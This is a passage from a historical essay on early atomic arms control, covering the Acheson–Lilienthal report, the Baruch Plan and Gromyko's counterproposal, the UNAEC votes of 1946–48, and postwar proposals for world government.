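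The Acheson–Lilienthal report suggested that people might never learn to reproduce the reactions that power the sun, in which light nuclei join together. The United States soon did so, in a test explosion in 1952. This would have done only limited damage to the plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and control of uranium would still have covered it.

Geology was a bigger problem for the plan. Groves signed the committee's letter recommending the report, although he had already ruled out controlling all of the world's uranium. Stalin's government later mined poor ore regardless of cost. A state using poor ore has many places to dig, and its mining would give no warning if nobody was looking there.

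*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that a secret program big enough to be worth the risk would need so many conspicuous undertakings, from the mine to the bomb, that it "should be impossible to hide". An earlier chapter is less certain, and does not rule out that a government could conceal even a vast effort. The United States had just done something close to that with the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people and which most Americans first heard of after Hiroshima. But the United States did not have foreign geologists and engineers working all over the country, as every state would under the plan.

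### Dividing safe work from dangerous work

The consultants proposed giving an international Authority a monopoly only of "dangerous activities", the atomic work that could lead to a bomb. They rejected a monopoly of all atomic work because it "would be hard to live under", they wrote in the text that Famous Trials reprints. It would upset industry and bring back, to a lesser degree, the irritation, suspicion and deceit that they expected from inspection. In time people might stop supporting it.

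The Acheson–Lilienthal report called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after slight changes, one of three problems: getting the raw materials, making enough fissile material of the right quality, or turning that material into weapons. This held even if a country would need other plants as well to finish a bomb. Work was safe if, with a little supervision, it could not contribute to a bomb, whatever the operator intended.

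| Work | Class | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | It supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | It makes fissile material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Dangerous | It makes fissile material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | It turns fissile material into weapons |
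| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | It has no bearing on bombs |
| Running small research reactors | Safe | They hold too little material, in a form unsuited to bombs |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which somebody has spoiled for use in bombs | Safe with supervision | Turning the fuel into bombs would be slow and conspicuous |

The two classes depended on each other. Safe power reactors would burn fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and those plants would give off a lot of usable heat. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. The Authority would thus produce about half the world's atomic power, and nations and companies could compete to produce the rest. The consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to move as the science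 changed, so someone would need the expertise to redraw it.

### What the Authority would do

The Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, survey the world for more, and run the mines and refineries. It would then build and run the enrichment plants and the large reactors. It would also take ownership of Hanford and Oak Ridge.

The Authority would also license the safe work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that a government wanting a research reactor submit the design, take advice on it and lease the fuel. The Authority would still own the fuel, and the lease would give its staff a right to visit. A power reactor would have no place to insert uranium or thorium, which could turn into new fissile material. The builders might have to use iron or lead for its structure and make those parts impossible to remove.

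Most inspection would take place in the course of other work. Geologists on a survey would notice an unauthorized mine, and an engineer helping with a reactor would see how its operators were using it. The consultants planned systematic, large-scale inspection only for raw materials, so the plan relied heavily on the hope that ore was scarce. If the Authority suspected a place that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international court, which might ask the government to let the Authority in. The consultants admitted that this idea raised "a host of questions", one of which is what would happen if the government refused.

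The inspectors had to do research themselves. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous, but no law of nature required them to be, and the Authority had to be the first to know if someone found a way to build a small one. For the same reason it would do research on atomic explosives, and it alone would have the legal right to do so. Barnard and colleagues thought it dangerous for nobody to know what such weapons could become, and just as dangerous to let rival nations find out.

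Research was also supposed to solve the recruiting problem. Young people had flocked to the airlines because aviation was growing, and the consultants expected atomic energy to have the same appeal. They also wrote that safeguards could succeed only if they were built around the hopeful uses of the atom. Two years later Oppenheimer thought this appeal had worked on scientists and hardly anyone else. Atomic power was years or decades away, and it had nothing to offer people who were hungry and homeless after the war.

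### Strategic balance and the year of warning

The Authority's plants had to stand on some country's territory, and the Authority would have no army to defend them. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token if the host country tried to seize a plant.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the mines, plants and stockpiles so that no major power had a great advantage over the others. The consultants called this a "strategic balance" and wanted it written into the Authority's charter. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and could take over the plants on theirs. The Authority would also keep stocks of bomb-grade material as small as it reasonably could. The consultants estimated that the country would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war, which would give other countries time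 to prepare.

The consultants saw why the existing arrangement could not reassure other countries. Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, so other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret projects of their own. They would feel safer only when the Authority ran similar plants within their borders. The plan would therefore have put something like Hanford in the Soviet Union. It promised that nobody could start to use the means of making bombs without everyone else knowing, but not that those means would be kept from rivals, as they would have to be under the argument that a monopoly provides security.

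The promised year starts at the seizure and assumes that the country has not already designed a bomb in secret or hidden some fissile material, either of which would shorten it. The balance was meant for the major powers. A small country with no plant would have nothing to seize in reply and would need a larger country to defend it.

The consultants accepted that if the plan broke down, the result would be an arms race from a roughly equal start. They argued that a race was already under way, and that without their plan it would go on with no warning.

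### Denaturing

The consultants believed that fissile material could be denatured, or made useless for bombs but left good for power, which would make the plan easier to accept. The Authority would mix in another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight) that would spoil the explosion and that ordinary chemistry could not remove. Uranium-238, for example, denatures uranium-235.

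Much of the plan depended on denaturing. Power reactors counted as safe because their fuel was denatured, and this left half of atomic power to nations and companies. The Authority would also denature its own stocks where it could, to lengthen the warning after a seizure. Barnard and colleagues wrote that no known method could make an effective bomb from denatured material without first removing the added isotope, which would take a complex plant, though a smaller one than Oak Ridge or Hanford. They thought a country that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs, but noted that new discoveries could change this.

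The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and newspaper readers could easily conclude that science had found a way to make the atom harmless. Groves then convened twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had helped write the report. In their statement of 9 April (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*), they said that the report had never claimed denaturing was enough by itself, and that such a claim would be false. They still expected denaturing to "play a helpful part".

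But the scientists also conceded that denatured material could in some cases still make a bomb, though a much weaker one. They estimated that building a plant to separate the isotopes and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant would need only months. They warned that it would be unwise to count on denaturing for even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

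That condition is hard to meet, because a hidden enrichment plant is one of the things inspectors would most want to find. Denaturing would give a long delay only if inspection had already succeeded; otherwise the delay would shrink to months.

The idea turned out to be less sound for plutonium than for uranium. The isotope plutonium-240 gives off stray neutrons that tend to make a bomb fizzle, but designers found ways around much of this problem, and even a fizzle can be a very large explosion by ordinary standards. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of this isotope, and disclosed the test in 1977. Most nuclear power stations still run on uranium that is too dilute for a bomb, but a country with an enrichment plant can enrich it further.

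Without denaturing, large power reactors would have counted as dangerous under the consultants' own criteria. The Authority would then have had to own nearly all of atomic power, and the plan would have come much closer to the total monopoly that the consultants had called hard to live under.

### The transition, with American bombs last

The consultants called the order of these steps "scheduling" and fixed very little of it. Control of raw materials had to come first, because everything else depended on it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* leaves the rest to negotiation, including the timing for the American plants, the stock of fissile material and the bombs. The consultants reasoned that the schedule would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it would work once they had.

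Acheson's committee was more specific in its covering letter, which Barnard and colleagues printed at the front. The letter said the transfer would start with ore, then move to plants and then to explosives. Information would also be released in stages. The UNAEC would need some theory to discuss the plan at all. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when governments set it up, industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb only at the end. The United States would have to stop making bombs "at some stage", according to the letter, but would not have to do so when the talks began or when the Authority opened. Only the American government could decide the date.

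Both groups acknowledged that the disclosures could shorten the American lead. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five, although it seriously doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could build a bomb that fast. The consultants thought the saving might be nothing, or a year or so. They pointed out that seven leading Manhattan Project scientists had already recommended releasing all of this information eventually, even without international control.

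The consultants also assured worried Americans that at least some of the plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan collapsed. That was a good argument to put to Congress, but it also gave Stalin a reason to be suspicious.

The consultants thought that the monopoly would change profoundly within five to twenty years in any case. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years after the report. The United States would therefore have given up much less under the plan than almost anyone in Washington supposed, and it had less time to bargain with the monopoly than they thought.

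### Who would restrain the Authority, and who would punish a violator

Some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, was to oversee the Authority. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compared this to the way congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversee American agencies. It also called for staff from many nations and close contact between the Authority and the governments it served. The comparison with Congress is not very reassuring, since Congress can cut off an agency's money by majority vote, while a single permanent member could have blocked action in the Security Council.

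The Authority's weakness was the better protection against its becoming tyrannical. It could not defend its own plants, let alone threaten a major power with them. But it was also too weak to stop a government that had decided to break the rules.

The consultants left it to other nations to respond to a violation. A violation would call for "immediate international action or countermeasures", but they did not say what these would be, who would order them or whether a government could veto them. According to the Global Governance Forum, Baruch objected that the plan gave only early warning of a state that was rearming, and his own version added punishments. Oppenheimer told him that international law could not prevent war unless it applied to individual citizens, as federal law does in the United States, and that an effective plan would need "world government in the field of atomic energy".

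The consultants called their work "a place to begin" and did not claim it was a finished treaty. They asked doubters to compare its risks with those of a world in which every nation that could make atomic bombs did so. Byrnes was more guarded, and his foreword presented the report as a basis for public discussion, not as American policy.

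## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet counterproposal and the deadlock at the United Nations

### Why Truman chose Baruch

Truman named Bernard Baruch the American representative on the UNAEC on 18 March 1946, ten days before the State Department published the consultants' report. Byrnes released the report only as a basis for discussion, so the United States still had no official plan. Baruch, who was 75, had made a fortune in finance and advised presidents of both parties. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, attributes the choice mainly to Congress, which was still debating the bill on domestic atomic energy. Many members feared that the administration would give away too much, and they trusted Baruch. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he put in writing that there would be no treaty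 or disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without Congress's consent.

Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's policy. He was not satisfied until Truman and Byrnes assured him that his own views would count. He then picked a delegation that included two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and a mining engineer, Fred Searls. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticize him. Hancock did not want the consultants anyway, because he thought scientists carried the inflexibility of their subject into politics. The delegation had a scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, who had done the same job for Groves, but the people who had worked out the reasons for each part of the plan would not take part in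 the negotiations when other governments asked to change it.

### What Baruch changed

At first Baruch wanted to propose disarmament in all weapons, because he thought nothing less could guarantee safety. Byrnes told him that this would be "a serious mistake", and a senator advised him to keep to his assignment. Wu suggests that being limited to atomic energy made Baruch more determined to make that one agreement as secure as he could.

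Baruch did this mainly by adding penalties. When he raised the idea with Acheson's committee and the consultants, they opposed it unanimously. Lilienthal granted that their plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security. Baruch also consulted seven senior commanders. On 24 May he asked one of them, Admiral William Leahy, for views on international control and on how to outlaw war. According to Wu, Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that penalties would work or that other countries would accept them, while General Carl Spaatz liked the idea. The commanders' advice had no effect on the policy. Baruch kept pressing Byrnes, and Truman approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto over them.

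Baruch presented the plan at the UNAEC's opening session on 14 June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb. He said that renunciation without guarantees had failed before, and that no country would give up a winning weapon in exchange for words. He believed the public wanted "an international law with teeth in it", and he proposed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who broke the agreement.

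Baruch listed five offenses: having or using an atomic bomb, having or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's plants, willfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its license. The treaty would fix the penalties in advance. It could also hold individuals responsible, on the principles that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg. But a permanent member of the Security Council could break the treaty and then veto its own punishment. Baruch therefore proposed that no state should have a veto in such cases. He stressed that he wanted to change the veto rule only for atomic energy.

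Baruch also argued that there would be no time for a debate. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, and much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had counted on a delay of roughly a year to protect other countries, but Baruch saw it as a deadline for responding.

Like the consultants, Baruch put raw materials first. One of the Authority's earliest tasks was to be finding out how much uranium and thorium each country had, and it would then keep surveying. The Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners where its uranium was while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, soon raised this problem of timing with Truman.

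Besides adding penalties, Baruch gave private industry a larger role. The consultants wanted the Authority to own or lease the mines, but Baruch's delegation preferred to license private ones, and he suggested the vaguer word "dominion" for the Authority's power over ore. A later American memorandum gave the Authority ownership of all uranium and thorium once they were mined, but left the mining in national or private hands. Baruch told the UNAEC that, once controls were in place, the Authority should interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements.

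Allowing national and private mines made the plan more acceptable to American business, but it meant giving up the consultants' "red light" rule, under which any mine outside the Authority would have been illegal. Inspectors would instead have to check where the ore went. Baruch kept the rule for the plants that made fissile material, where an unauthorized operation would still be an "unambiguous danger signal".

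In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority full information on production, but only after an adequate system of control, including penalties, was working. When a reporter asked about the Soviet counterproposal at a press conference on 20 June, Truman said only that he endorsed Baruch's plan and, when pressed, that his endorsement covered "all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library transcript, 1946).

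### Gromyko's proposal of 19 June

Gromyko answered Baruch five days later with a plan that reversed the order. His three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would ban the bomb first. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* gives the main terms. Governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and within six months pass laws setting severe penalties for violations. Any country could sign, whether or not it belonged to the United Nations, and the ban would have no end date. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to prevent harmful uses of atomic energy, including ways of making states comply.

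He defended this order by arguing that the bombs were the danger and that only one country had any. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, he asked at a later meeting why anyone should be building up a stockpile if everyone agreed that atomic energy should serve peaceful purposes. He also said on 19 June that the secret could not belong to one country or group of countries indefinitely. The American government had said the same in the Agreed Declaration.

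The draft was weak on enforcement because it left each government to punish violators, even if that government had itself built a bomb in secret. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko later explained that the Security Council could also impose sanctions if necessary. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there, and he told reporters that the veto should stay "in any circumstances". He thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace.

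Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied that earlier weapons bans gave little reason to expect more from a ban on atomic weapons. *Soviet's Proposal*, in Papers Past, reports that he cited bans on poisoned wells, explosive projectiles and dum-dum bullets, and the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, after which all the major states continued their research and had large stocks by the Second World War. The gas protocol only partly supports his argument. It prohibited using gas but not possessing it, and the major powers largely refrained from using gas in that war, as Summerscales points out. The promise was thus accompanied by restraint in use but did not eliminate the stocks, and Gromyko was asking for both restraint and elimination.

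His ban would also have weakened the United States less than American critics feared. The country had only a handful of bombs, and the draft did not close the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. With those plants and its bomb designers, the United States could have rearmed faster than any other country could arm. This made the three-month deadline less dangerous to the United States and less valuable to the Soviet Union.

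### Why the Soviet Union objected to the Authority

Gromyko's objections concerned who would run the Authority as well as the veto. Under the American plan, the Authority would decide by majority vote. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the Soviets complained that the majority clearly belonged to the United States. The Soviet Union could count only on Poland among the twelve governments on the UNAEC, and it had perhaps six reliable votes in a General Assembly of more than fifty. Because the Authority would own or manage the most important atomic plants in every country, a majority friendly to Washington could have decided how much atomic industry the Soviet Union got and where it was located.

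The Authority was supposed to solve the problem of trusting a single nation with the bomb, but it did so only for governments that expected to be in the majority. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", according to Wu, and said it would lead the Authority to interfere in states' internal affairs and eventually act arbitrarily. Molotov told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan came from a wish to preserve the American monopoly.

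The other governments in the majority had their own reasons for wanting inspectors in the Soviet Union, though, and did not simply follow the United States. Britain backed the plan even though it had just lost its atomic partnership with the Americans, and Canada and the Netherlands tried to soften the wording on the veto. But the Soviet government expected to lose every vote, so it had little reason to care whether the majority acted from loyalty or conviction.

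### The argument over the veto

Baruch held that the treaty would be worthless if a country that broke it could veto its own punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the widely read newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann answered that the veto made no practical difference. They argued that only war or the threat of war could stop a great power from building atomic bombs in breach of the treaty, and that other countries would decide whether to fight regardless of any vote at the United Nations. Wallace put this to Truman in a letter of 23 July 1946, writing that once somebody had broken the treaty, the other signatories would be free to act, even to declare war. Acheson later wrote that the talk of punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse it.

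Baruch was "quite aware", according to an account Wu quotes, that the ultimate penalty might be war. He wanted governments to accept this in advance, so that a state tempted to cheat would know what to expect. He also thought it dishonest to let the public believe that a plan would protect them if it only gave a warning. In a speech that October, he answered the complaint about sovereignty by saying that every treaty limits sovereignty a little and that the freedom to sign such treaties is part of being sovereign. In late December he said that only would-be violators wanted a veto.

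The Soviet wish for a veto did not show that the Soviet Union was planning to cheat, any more than the American wish for one had shown that the United States was planning aggression. American officials had insisted on a veto when they negotiated the UN Charter. They had looked for a formula that would let the Security Council override a permanent member, but dropped the idea because the administration would not let the United Nations order American troops into action without American consent. Congress would not have agreed to it either.

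Baruch's delegation also conceded much of the critics' case in a memorandum of 12 July. The delegation noted that Article 51 of the Charter lets states defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic attack. States could then have acted against a violator without asking the Security Council, whether or not the veto was kept.

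The rule against vetoes might have mattered more if the violator was a small country allied with a great power. American officials expected violations to come from the Soviet Union or one of its allies. A Soviet veto could have kept the United Nations from authorizing action against an ally such as Poland. If the veto were removed, countries could have attacked with legal authority, which might have helped them win public support at home. They would still have been at war with a Soviet ally, and perhaps with the Soviet Union.

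So Baruch's demand offered a modest legal advantage but did serious diplomatic harm. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on early arms control negotiations in the State Department, thought it let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the Charter, which the United States had helped to write, and spend less time defending his government's resistance to foreign ownership and inspection.

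### The Bikini tests

On 1 July 1946, less than two weeks after Gromyko's speech, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of empty warships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The armed services wanted to learn what the weapon did to ships. Truman had approved the tests in January and later postponed them by six weeks, so they began as the talks were opening. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, commented that the explosion had damaged belief in American talk of disarmament more than it had damaged the ships.

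The Bikini tests broke no promise, since Baruch had said that the United States would keep making bombs until controls were working, and nobody had agreed on any controls. But the tests made it easy for Soviet writers to argue that the Americans meant to improve the bomb rather than give it up. On 24 July Gromyko told a UNAEC committee that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The second Bikini bomb exploded under water that same afternoon, New York time. It drenched the target ships in radioactive spray, and the navy could not clean most of them.

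### The technical report

With the diplomats stuck, the UNAEC asked its Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. The scientists decided to consider only the technical facts, most of which came from the Smyth Report and the Acheson–Lilienthal report. On 2 October they reported that they did "not find any basis in the available scientific facts" for thinking that effective control was technologically unfeasible.

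This double negative was the nearest the two sides came to a common position, and it committed no one to much. The scientists had found no technical obstacle, but they had not said that any particular system would work or recommended specific safeguards. The Soviet member called even these conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because the information behind them was limited and incomplete. His objection had some merit, since the Americans were keeping the manufacturing details secret until there was a treaty.

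Another UNAEC committee then worked out safeguards for each kind of atomic work. It found that checking declared plants was much easier than finding undeclared ones. To search for hidden plants, inspectors would have to go wherever they had reason to look. The committee expected this to conflict with national sovereignty but left the problem for later. It followed Baruch on mines, concluding that international ownership of ore still in the ground was not "mandatory".

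### The vote of 30 December 1946

The UNAEC had resolved in November to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. On 5 December Baruch introduced a resolution setting out the main American principles, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, and pressed for a decision. Gromyko sent the text to Moscow on 16 December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The next day he stopped taking part in the discussion and said he needed more time to study the resolution.

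Gromyko returned for the final meeting on 30 December, which Kihss (1946) covered for the New York Herald Tribune in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. He spoke in English, which he did not usually do, and handed out copies of his remarks. He called Baruch's comment about would-be violators "light-minded" and asked the UNAEC to remove the veto clause and go through the rest item by item. The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the clause separately, to show how much the members agreed on, but then dropped the idea. Ten governments voted for the whole report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Polish delegate, Oscar Lange, said that some passages lacked the agreement of all five great powers but that the commission had done "great work" on basic issues.

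Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan. Truman wrote in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* that the vote of ten to nothing was a tribute to the proposal's fairness. The body that voted could only make recommendations. Its report went forward despite the abstentions, but it still needed action by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947.

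Gromyko's position changed slightly in the six months after Baruch's speech, though *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive site, is nearly right that neither side "budged an inch" in that time. At the meeting of 30 December, Gromyko called it "indisputable" that the control body should take some decisions by majority vote under its own rules. Molotov had already accepted this for day-to-day operations. The Soviet Union still wanted a veto over punishment, but it was no longer asking for one over every inspection.

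Bechhoefer thought that the United States should have explored this offer, because voting inside the control body was far less sensitive than the veto in the Security Council. He cited a Soviet amendment of 1947, made after Baruch had resigned, but Gromyko had used almost the same words while Baruch was still negotiating. Baruch simply moved that the commission adopt the report. He had come to think that the United States could have the plan on its own terms if it insisted. "After all, we've got it and they haven't", he said (quoted in Williams 2005, *The Quick and the Dead*).

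It is unclear whether the offer would have led to an agreement. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had.

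### Soviet offers on inspection and the end of the talks

The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the problem back to the UNAEC in March 1947. Some of the Americans who had worked on the plan wanted to withdraw from the talks, but their allies talked them out of it. The UNAEC then rejected twelve Soviet amendments because they would have changed basic features of the majority's plan.

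On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union submitted fuller proposals. It now accepted an international control commission that would inspect declared mines and plants periodically and carry out special investigations when it suspected a violation. This was a real change from the previous summer, when Gromyko had said inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. But nations would keep their own plants, inspectors could not be stationed in them permanently, and the ban on the bomb still had to come before international control.

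The majority replied that the Soviet plan consisted mostly of bookkeeping and "virtually ignored" hidden plants. The plan's special investigations did not solve this problem, because inspectors who saw only what a government had declared would seldom find reason to suspect anything else. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had already considered and rejected much the same system.

The majority also made a serious attempt to address Soviet fears that the Authority would have arbitrary power. The UNAEC's second report, in September 1947, described the Authority as a trustee that would own uranium and dangerous plants on behalf of all the signatories. The treaty would settle how to divide plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a majority on the Authority could not later shift them to one side's advantage. Twenty-one proposals covered the rights and limits of inspectors, including when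 they would need a court warrant. None of this changed the Soviet position that no international body should own or manage plants on Soviet soil.

| Date | Body | Matter | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 December 1946 | UNAEC | First report, with the American principles | 10 for, none against; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| September 1947 | UNAEC | Second report, with detailed powers for the Authority | 10 for; the Soviet Union against; Poland abstained |
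| June 1948 | Security Council | Approval of all the UNAEC's reports | Soviet veto |
| November 1948 | General Assembly | Approval of the majority's plan | 40 for, 6 against, 4 abstentions |

The Security Council was busy with Palestine and the conflict between India and Pakistan, and never took up the second report. In May 1948 the UNAEC declared an impasse in its third report and asked to suspend its work. The commission had not settled the stages by which the United States would give up its bombs, because its members saw no use in planning a transition to a system they had not agreed on.

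The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records that the Council had the third report before it on 16 June. Baruch's clause would not have prevented the veto that followed, even if it had been in force. The clause covered only the punishment of states that had already joined the treaty, and no voting rule could make the Soviet Union join.

That autumn the Soviet Union made one more concession. It stopped insisting that the ban come first and proposed that a treaty banning the bomb and a treaty on control take effect at the same time. The two sides still disagreed about what the second treaty should contain. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a nonbinding resolution and told the UNAEC to keep talking. The talks deteriorated, and in November 1949 the Assembly agreed to suspend them. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, ending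 the American monopoly.

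## World government as the answer to the bomb

The deadlock at the United Nations did not surprise the world federalists, who believed that no treaty among sovereign states could control the bomb. They wanted a government above the states that would hold the world's armed force. Drawing on the historian Lawrence Wittner, Daley writes in *The Case for a World Republic* that this was the disarmament movement's ultimate aim for several years after Hiroshima. The idea divided the older peace groups, which had united behind the UN Charter that the Senate approved by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945. Fagley (1946) observed in *World Government vs. World Community* that news of the bomb, about two weeks after the vote, reopened their old quarrels over world organization.

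### Why a treaty would not be enough

The movement's most influential book, *The Anatomy of Peace*, came out shortly before Hiroshima, and its argument did not depend on the bomb. Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, argued in it that wars occur wherever sovereign groups come into contact with no law over them. Towns and feudal lords fought each other until a larger state took over their power to make war, and Reves thought nations would stop only in the same way. A treaty leaves every signatory sovereign, so in his view it leaves the cause of war in place. *The Scapegoat* (1947), the Spectator's review of the British edition, notes that the book had its great success only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

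Reves overstated his case. The United States and Canada were both sovereign and shared a long border, yet neither expected the other to attack. But his argument fit governments that feared each other, and the UNAEC talks went much as he would have predicted.

Albert Einstein recommended the book in an Atlantic Monthly article of November 1945, which the broadcaster Raymond Swing wrote up for him, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. The New Zealand Herald reprinted the article as *Control of Atomic Bomb*. Einstein wanted the United States to offer the secret of the bomb to a world government, which it would found with Britain and the Soviet Union. All three would put their entire military strength under it. The Soviet government would write the first draft of the constitution, because it was the only one of the three without the secret. Einstein opposed giving the secret to the United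 Nations or the Soviet Union. He compared that to a man who wants a business partner and begins by giving him half his money, which the partner could use to start a rival firm.

The American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) had already written in *The Atomic Issue* that nobody could hand the secret of the bomb to an international commission, because most of it was not secret. The same was true of a world government, which would also have needed the uranium, the plants and the armies.

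After two years of failed talks, Einstein wrote an open letter, which The Mahurangi Magazine reprints as *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947). He argued that no nation would give more than "lip service" to treaties while it considered atomic energy and armaments vital to its security. Governments had to act as though war would come, and their preparations frightened other governments and made war more likely. Baruch and Gromyko had run into this problem when each asked the other side to take the first risk.

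A common government would solve the problem only if states could create it without taking the same risk. Thomas Finletter, a federalist who later became Truman's secretary of the air force, thought they had to create it all at once. No nation could give up its defenses before it had security, he wrote, so "the first step must necessarily be the final one". In *The Problem of World Government*, the American international lawyer Herbert Briggs (1947) quoted this passage against him and wrote that, if it meant anything, it meant there was no hope for a world state.

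### A federation with power over arms alone

Federalists disagreed about how much power the new government should have. According to *The Politics of World Federation* (Baratta, 2004), Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer, thought nations would hand over only the minimum needed to keep the peace. They would keep all other powers, and could give the federation more by amendment once they trusted it.

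Einstein moved toward this minimal version. In 1945 he had wanted a world government to intervene wherever a minority oppressed a majority and so created instability that leads to war. He named Spain and Argentina but exempted the Soviet Union, although he agreed that a minority ruled there too. In *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein, 1947), he preferred to limit the government to security. Nations would pool their forces and keep only local police. The government would mix soldiers from different countries and post them away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments, so that they would not serve local loyalties. Einstein thought the United Nations should have atomic bombs once it had its own forces, but only to deter an atomic attack by an aggressor or a rebellious member.

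Einstein relied on elections and on the world government's narrow powers to restrain it. People in each member country would elect their representatives by secret ballot, and there would be no military secrets. But a government with all the weapons could take more powers if its soldiers obeyed. Briggs added that overwhelming military power "must have a geographical location", and that the people living there would still think like Russians or Americans. Regiments of mixed nationality were a partial answer, though Austria-Hungary was a discouraging model because its army broke up along national lines in 1918. Einstein also wanted to forbid members to leave, which he admitted might lead to civil war.

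Clark did not publish a full minimal plan until 1958, in *World Peace through World Law*, written with the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn. Under the plan, as Baratta (2024) describes it in *Oppenheimer on Ending the Nuclear Arms Race*, states would disarm in steps over ten years. Only a World Peace Force would have arms, and it would recruit its members individually to make them loyal to the federation. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and India would each have 30 of the 625 votes in an assembly, so neither superpower could control it or block its decisions alone.

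### A full world state

Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, and Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, a professor of literature there, led a committee that spent nearly two years on a more ambitious design. Borgese thought a world government with power only over security would be a police state, able to enforce the peace but not to address the injustices he saw as the root of the crisis.

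*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) proposed a world government with its own taxes and currency, and authority over boundaries, trade, transport and migration. Its laws would bind individuals as well as states. Voters would elect one delegate for every million people to a convention that met every three years. The delegates would choose a president and a council of 99, with nine seats reserved for each of nine regions.

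A Chamber of Guardians would have sole control of the armed forces. Its members would be the president and six Council members elected for three years by the Council and the Grand Tribunal, a court of sixty judges. No serving officer could be a Guardian, and no three of the seven could come from the same region. The Guardians would limit each state's militia, and only the world government could make arms beyond that limit. The Council would vote on the Guardians' ordinary budget but could not overrule their technical and strategic decisions, which they could keep secret.

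In an emergency that endangered the world republic, the Guardians could propose suspending freedom of speech, the press, assembly and travel. Two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the Grand Tribunal had to agree. The same majorities could give the president extraordinary powers. Each grant could last at most six months, but the draft put no limit on renewals. An official called the Tribune of the People would defend the rights of individuals and minorities in court.

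These checks had two serious weaknesses. A Guardian lost his seat if most of the Guardians expected a revolt in his region, unless all his colleagues voted to keep him. A majority could have used this rule to remove an opponent. The president also chaired the Guardians, served as chief justice and appointed the judges. Two-thirds of the Council could veto an appointment, but the first president would still have picked all sixty members of the court that had to approve his emergency powers.

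### How much sovereignty the American plan would have moved

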